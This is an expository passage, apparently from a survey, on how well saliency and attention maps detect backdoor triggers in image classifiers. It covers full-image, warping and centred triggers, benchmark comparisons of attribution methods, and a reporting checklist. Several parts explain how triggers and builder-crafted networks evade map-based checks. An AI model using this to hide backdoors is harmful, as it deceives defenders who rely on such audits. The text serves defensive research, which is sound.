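### Triggers that cover the whole image

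The trigger share doesn't work for a blended pattern or a wave, because these triggers cover the whole image. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses a related score called trigger recall, the portion of the trigger's pixels that lie in the brightest k% of the map. This score works for a patch but not for a trigger that covers the whole image, because the brightest 10% of the pixels always contain exactly 10% of such a trigger.

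A picture of the map can also hide a strong response to the trigger. Take an 8 by 8 map in which a frog fills 16 cells with a value of 4, and the other 48 cells have a value of 1. Suppose a sine-wave trigger adds 3 to every cell. The map's total rises from 112 to 304, but min-max normalisation sets the frog's cells to 1 and the rest to 0 in both cases, so the two pictures are identical.

Dividing by the total would reveal a change, but not a bright spot. The frog's share of the map falls from 57% to 37%, and the entropy rises from 3.93 to 4.12. A bright patch trigger usually lowers the entropy, so a defender who looks only for unusually focused maps would miss the wave. DetectViT, for instance, catches such triggers only with its second score.

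Warping triggers are also hard to detect with attention maps, because they change the image mainly along edges, where the map of a clean image is often bright anyway. Shifting pixels changes a frog's outline a lot but leaves a plain blue sky almost the same.

The simplest check is to compare the map with that of the same image without the trigger, using raw totals as well as normalised maps. A stronger check is to change the image and observe the network's answer. Yang and colleagues replace the brightest pixels of a triggered image with the same pixels from the clean image. This avoids the problem with grey boxes, which can confuse a network simply because its training images contained none. They then measure how far the class scores have moved back:

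```
remaining = (target score after replacement − clean target score) / (triggered target score − clean target score)
recovered = (true-label score after replacement − triggered true-label score) / (clean true-label score − triggered true-label score)
result    = recovered² + (1 − remaining)²
```

The result is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 2 if it fully restores both scores. Suppose the trigger raises the target score from 2 to 12 and lowers the score for "frog" from 10 to 4. If both scores are 7 after the replacement, half of each change remains and the result is 0.5. Yang and colleagues include both labels because a replacement could lower the target score without restoring the correct answer.

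This measure needs no trigger area, so it also suits faint triggers, and it has been tested with invisible patterns that differ from image to image. Replacing any pixels removes part of a full-image trigger, so the fair comparison is with replacing the same number of random pixels, much like the random region that Subramanya and colleagues used for WaNet.

A trigger can also change the style of the whole picture. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted four such triggers in a ResNet-50, including one that gives an image the look of wood grain. The triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images. Casper and colleagues then used nine methods that need no triggered image and instead synthesise pictures that push the network towards the target label. People shown these pictures had to pick the trigger from eight options. None of the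 nine methods succeeded for the style triggers.

### Triggers on top of the object

Most objects in CIFAR-10 are near the centre of the image, so an attacker who puts the trigger there may cause little visible change in the map. Li and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to design an attack against their own repair, with the centred black-and-white squares of varying strength described earlier. They repaired these networks with fine-tuning or NAD:

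| Trigger strength | ASR before repair | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.85% | 7.51% | 4.92% |
| 0.5 | 99.87% | 7.65% | 3.98% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 12.65% | 4.08% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 90.77% | 5.83% |

At full strength, the backdoor still worked on nine images in ten after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy did not reveal this, since it was similar after fine-tuning (79.56%) and NAD (80.41%).

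Li and colleagues suggest that a trigger in the centre of an image is harder to overwrite with clean images than one at the edge. This fits their explanation for why fine-tuning did fairly well against the checkerboard trigger in the corner. Fine-tuning uses random crops that add black borders to some images, and these borders may resemble the trigger and help the network unlearn it.

Position can't be the whole explanation, because the three weaker triggers were in the centre too. The jump from 12.65% to 90.77% is abrupt for a modest increase in strength. Li and colleagues report one result per setting, so chance may have contributed. They also doubled NAD's β for the strongest trigger.

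The test shows that NAD can remove a backdoor with a centred trigger, but Li and colleagues did not report what happens to the maps. They expected such a trigger to shift attention only slightly and produce a weaker response. If so, the fine-tuned network's map at full strength might have a bright centre that looks like ordinary attention to the object, even though the backdoor is almost intact.

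A high trigger share, meaning the share of the map that falls in the trigger's area, is weak evidence when the trigger covers the object. Suppose a frog in the centre of the image gives that area 15% of the map, and adding the trigger raises this to 20%. That is well above the share in a flat map, but the trigger accounts for only five percentage points. Subtracting the clean image's map isolates this increase. Another check is to use images with the object off to one side, so that the trigger no longer covers it. Comparing Grad-CAM maps for the true label and the target label helps less than usual, because both may be bright in the centre.

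### Mapping methods that fail when the answer is known

A planted trigger gives researchers a rare chance to test the mapping methods themselves, because they know which pixels caused the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues did this with 36 backdoored networks, 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. In half of the networks, the trigger was a single grey square in one of three sizes, placed in the corner or at a random position. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture and had different target labels.

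They compared seven methods. The table gives averages over the 36 networks of the two scores described earlier, the overlap with the trigger and the recovering rate:

| Method | How it makes the map | Overlap | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation | Does the same but drops negative signals on the way back through the network | 0.49 | 0.68 |
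| Grad-CAM | Weights the last layer's channels by their effect on the score | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | Slides a cover over the image and records the change in the output | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Feature ablation | Changes fixed groups of pixels and records the change in the output | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image | 0.39 | 0.89 |

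Grad-CAM, which backdoor papers often use, has the lowest average on both scores. Its recovering rate depends heavily on the network, averaging 0.89 for ResNet-50, 0.56 for VGG-16 and 0.46 for AlexNet. Testing it only on ResNet-50 would therefore overstate how well it works on the other two.

LIME had the best recovering rate but one of the lowest overlaps, so its rectangles often contained the important pixels without matching the trigger's outline. It also did worse on large triggers. Its average recovering rate for a single grey square fell from 0.94 at 20 by 20 pixels to 0.67 at 60 by 60.

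The trigger's position can also make a method look better than it is. Occlusion moves its cover in fixed steps, which may line up with a trigger in the corner but not with one elsewhere. For the 60 by 60 square on ResNet-50, occlusion's recovering rate was 0.92 in the corner and 0.15 at random positions. The recovering rate can understate how well a method locates the trigger. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle covered nearly the whole trigger, but the few uncovered pixels were enough to keep the wrong label.

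Another kind of test detects methods whose maps barely depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its answers should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

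Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. With some other methods, a bird was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values were now unrelated to those in the original map. Taking absolute values before drawing the map would hide this change in the signs.

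These results seem to contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who found the highest overlap with guided Grad-CAM and the lowest with Grad-CAM. Both sets of results can be right if guided Grad-CAM mostly traces edges. A square pasted onto a photograph has sharp edges, so an edge map can outline it well without any information about why the network gave the target label. Running the methods on clean networks with the same images would show how much of the overlap comes from the image alone.

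In a related comparison, Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on a backdoored ResNet-50 and a backdoored VGG-19, and measured how well each map correlated with the area of a patch trigger. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. The patches were 64 by 64 pixel pictures, such as a smiley or a strawberry, placed at random positions. The researchers had blurred the patches' borders so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to a sharp outline, but lines inside the pictures may still have helped the edge detector. They also point out that a planted trigger is unusually strongly linked to its label, so real faults may be harder to find.

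Yang and colleagues object that the benchmark by Lin and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. A 60 by 60 patch, for example, could also affect it by hiding part of the object. Yang and colleagues' own benchmark uses translucent watermarks as well as the invisible patterns. It covers Grad-CAM and eight other methods, but excludes LIME and occlusion as computationally heavy and possibly unreliable, so it can't confirm LIME's good result.

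Neither benchmark includes activation maps or self-attention maps. The random-weights test would be especially useful for activation maps from shallow layers. Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods act like edge detectors even on a network with a single layer of random filters. If a shallow activation map stayed bright over the checkerboard with random weights, its brightness would come from the trigger's contrast and the network's design, not from training.

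Researchers still use this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a vision transformer called HiT changed a lot when its weights were randomized. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map that depends on the weights can still highlight the wrong place.

### Selected pictures and missing controls

Even a sound method can mislead if the reader sees only a few pictures from a backdoored network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much a control matters. They studied spurious cues, which are features that accompany a class in the training images but are unrelated to it. One cue was a hospital tag they added to the X-rays of a single age group.

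Such a cue works much like a trigger. When they added it to images from other classes, the networks that relied on it gave the associated class more than 85% of the time. Normal networks did so less than 10% of the time. For both kinds of network, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means that the two maps are identical:

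| Method | Hand X-rays: reliant / normal | Knee X-rays: reliant / normal | Dog photographs: reliant / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient map over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up gradients while the image fades in from black. The normal networks' maps were nearly as similar to the ideal map as the reliant networks' maps were, and for the gradient maps of dogs they were more similar. A researcher who saw only the reliant networks' maps would miss this and think that all four methods had exposed the tag.

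All four methods work on individual pixels. Grad-CAM may raise fewer false alarms of this kind, since its maps stayed steady when Xu and colleagues added a trigger to images for a clean AlexNet. Without the four-way comparison, however, the reader of a new study cannot tell whether this holds. A blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods reliably showed that a network relied on it.

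Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. In half of the conditions, people didn't know about possible spurious cues. For networks that relied on a cue, the median rating with SmoothGrad maps was 3 whether or not people had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected these networks, with a median of 2, had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism and argues, with a different scoring method, that some methods may detect unknown cues.

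Choosing which maps to print makes the missing control a bigger problem. Suppose a backdoored network's map highlights the trigger in only 30% of images. A researcher who looks at five random images has an 83% chance of finding at least one where it does. The researcher may print that one without intending to mislead, because the clearest picture is the natural choice for a paper.

Li and colleagues printed one image for each of two attacks. A single image proves little, even if the researcher chose it at random. At 95% confidence, one bright map out of one is compatible with a true rate of bright maps as low as 5%, while 100 out of 100 would put the rate at 97% or more.

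Some results in larger studies can also depend on only a few images. Lin and colleagues sampled 100 test images, but the recovering rates for one of their VGG-16 networks are all multiples of a quarter, and those for one of their ResNet-50 networks all match multiples of a seventh. The scores for these two networks may come from only four and seven images. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing images with a fixed rule before making any maps, such as taking the first 100 test images outside the target class.

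### Networks built to give innocent maps

Researchers have shown, as Lin and colleagues note, that a network's builder can make its maps highlight irrelevant regions. A normal-looking map is therefore no reason to trust a network from an unknown supplier.

A researcher who has the trigger can show that a map is misleading by editing the image. The network would still give the wrong answer if the original pixels were restored in the highlighted region, but would give the right one if they were restored where the trigger is. A defender without the trigger can't run this check and needs evidence other than maps.

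### A checklist for reporting maps

A study that bases a claim about a backdoor on attention maps should report:

- Maps of the same images with and without the trigger, from both the backdoored network and a clean one. For a method without an established record, it should add maps from a network with random weights.
- The number of images and networks, and the rule for choosing the images.
- A score for each layer that suits the type of trigger, with its average and spread over the images and its value for a flat map. For a spread-out trigger, the study should add the raw totals.
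- The ASR of each network beside its maps, and the label the network gave to every image shown.
- The ASR after replacing the highlighted region with the original pixels, and after doing the same to a random region of equal size. If the ASR falls from 96% to 20% in the first case and to 90% in the second, the map accounts for 70 of the 76 points.
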